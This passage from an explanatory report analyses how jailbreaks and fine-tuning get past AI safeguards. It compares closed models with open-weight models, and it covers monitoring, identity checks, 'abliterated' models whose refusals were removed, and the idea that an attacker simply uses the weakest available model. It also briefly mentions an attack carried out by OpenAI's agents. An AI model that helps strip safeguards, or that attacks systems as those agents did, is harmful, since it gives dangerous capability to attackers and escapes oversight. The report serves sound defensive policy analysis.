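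Astra's standard safeguards greatly limit what ordinary users can do. In OpenAI's tests, the model completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit under those safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the setting for approved defenders. Because the safeguards hold back an ability the model already has, these figures also suggest how much an attacker could gain by jailbreaking the standard version.

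Identity checks for sensitive uses have the same limitation, because somebody who jailbreaks the ordinary product avoids them. OpenAI asks individuals to verify their identity before they can use Daybreak Blue, and its biology programme admits only vetted organisations. Giving legitimate researchers a separate route lets the developer block more requests from everyone else. In the safety case, by contrast, the developer checks every user's identity, which makes it harder for banned users to return. Attackers may also take over an approved account, so OpenAI requires Daybreak Blue members to turn on extra account security.

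Continuous testing can reduce d because the developer may learn about a jailbreak sooner. It can also increase g if the testers try reworded copies of each blocked prompt. OpenAI and AISI already work in rounds of testing and repair. The table suggests that they should judge each round by how long its fixes withstand new variants, as well as how quickly OpenAI makes them.

Account-level monitoring reduces how much help each person gets while a jailbreak works. Repeated attempts to obtain dangerous help can reveal an attacker even if the monitoring doesn't recognise the wording of the prompts. OpenAI may respond by reviewing an account's other conversations, switching it to a stricter version of Astra's refusals, or banning it. In the earlier example, a ban after every three answers would force the attacker to use 20 accounts to get 60 answers. Identity checks at sign-up would make those accounts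 much harder to get. Neither measure helps much if the attacker needs only one answer, and OpenAI warns that people can split a harmful task between several accounts or products.

Monitoring also lets a developer respond after a safeguard has failed. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

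### Released weights can't be recalled

None of these measures works on a copy of an open-weight model that somebody runs on their own hardware. The developer can't see the conversations, ban the user or install a new classifier. Even if it releases a safer version, it can't make anyone delete the old one. A jailbreak for that copy can work for as long as people keep the copy, so d has no upper limit in the exposure calculation.

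Users who can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, may not need a jailbreak, because they can train it until it stops refusing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment that removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough. In AISI's tests, an open-weight model's safeguards fell about 15 times as fast as a closed model's. Davies says his team has seen much less progress where attackers can change the weights directly.

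One person can also do this work for many others. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a single modified model can reach a large number of users. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, under the term "abliterated", which describes models altered to stop refusing. Some entries may be copies or small variations of the same model, so there may be fewer distinct unprotected systems.

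Even reporting a jailbreak to the developer can't protect copies of the model that others have already downloaded. The security company Mindgard said in September 2026 that it had taken a week to jailbreak Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot. It alerted Moonshot but received no reply. Moonshot could still protect only the version on its own servers.

Developers can therefore best reduce the risk before release. They can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards was more than ten times as effective as other methods at making a model resist learning those skills through fine-tuning. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that enough fine-tuning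 can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make doing so expensive. They should also test the model after deliberately trying to make it dangerous, because attackers can do the same.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* disputes this case for restricting open weights, mainly because customers can also remove safeguards from a closed model if the company lets them fine-tune it, as researchers did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is true, but the company can screen the training examples or stop offering fine-tuning, while nobody can withdraw published weights.

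Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed Claude models blocked some of its work, so it used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged governments in a July 2026 letter not to prohibit open weights, arguing that they let people find and repair vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. A sensible decision about a particular model would weigh these benefits against what the model could do with all its safeguards removed.

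### The weakest available model

An attacker can also choose between models. For a given kind of help, the cost that matters is

C = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

where c₁ to cₙ are the costs of getting that help from each model able to provide it. A developer's patch reduces the total risk only if it raises this minimum. For any help that both Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 can give, doubling the cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 would leave the cheapest route at $58, FAR.AI's estimate for Grok. And once an unprotected open-weight model can give the same help, the minimum falls to little more than the cost of running it.

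The largest open-weight models require powerful hardware and skilled staff, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes the risk from them as greatest among well-resourced attackers. A novice may find it easier to jailbreak a familiar chatbot, so patching that chatbot can still help.

Criminals also don't seem to have moved to open models in large numbers, though the evidence for this is poor. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, says that most documented criminal activity has involved closed models. Two of its examples come from reports by Anthropic and OpenAI, which can monitor their own services. Nobody can similarly monitor models that people run on their own computers, so open-weight misuse could be common but undocumented.

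The weakest-model argument doesn't apply while only one well-defended model can give a certain kind of help, because attackers can't get around a patch by using another model. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. For hacking, a good safeguard on the most capable closed model may keep its newest abilities from most attackers for about half a year, and defenders can use the same model during that time to find and repair flaws. Those months are less useful against a biological weapon if a vaccine or treatment would take longer to develop.
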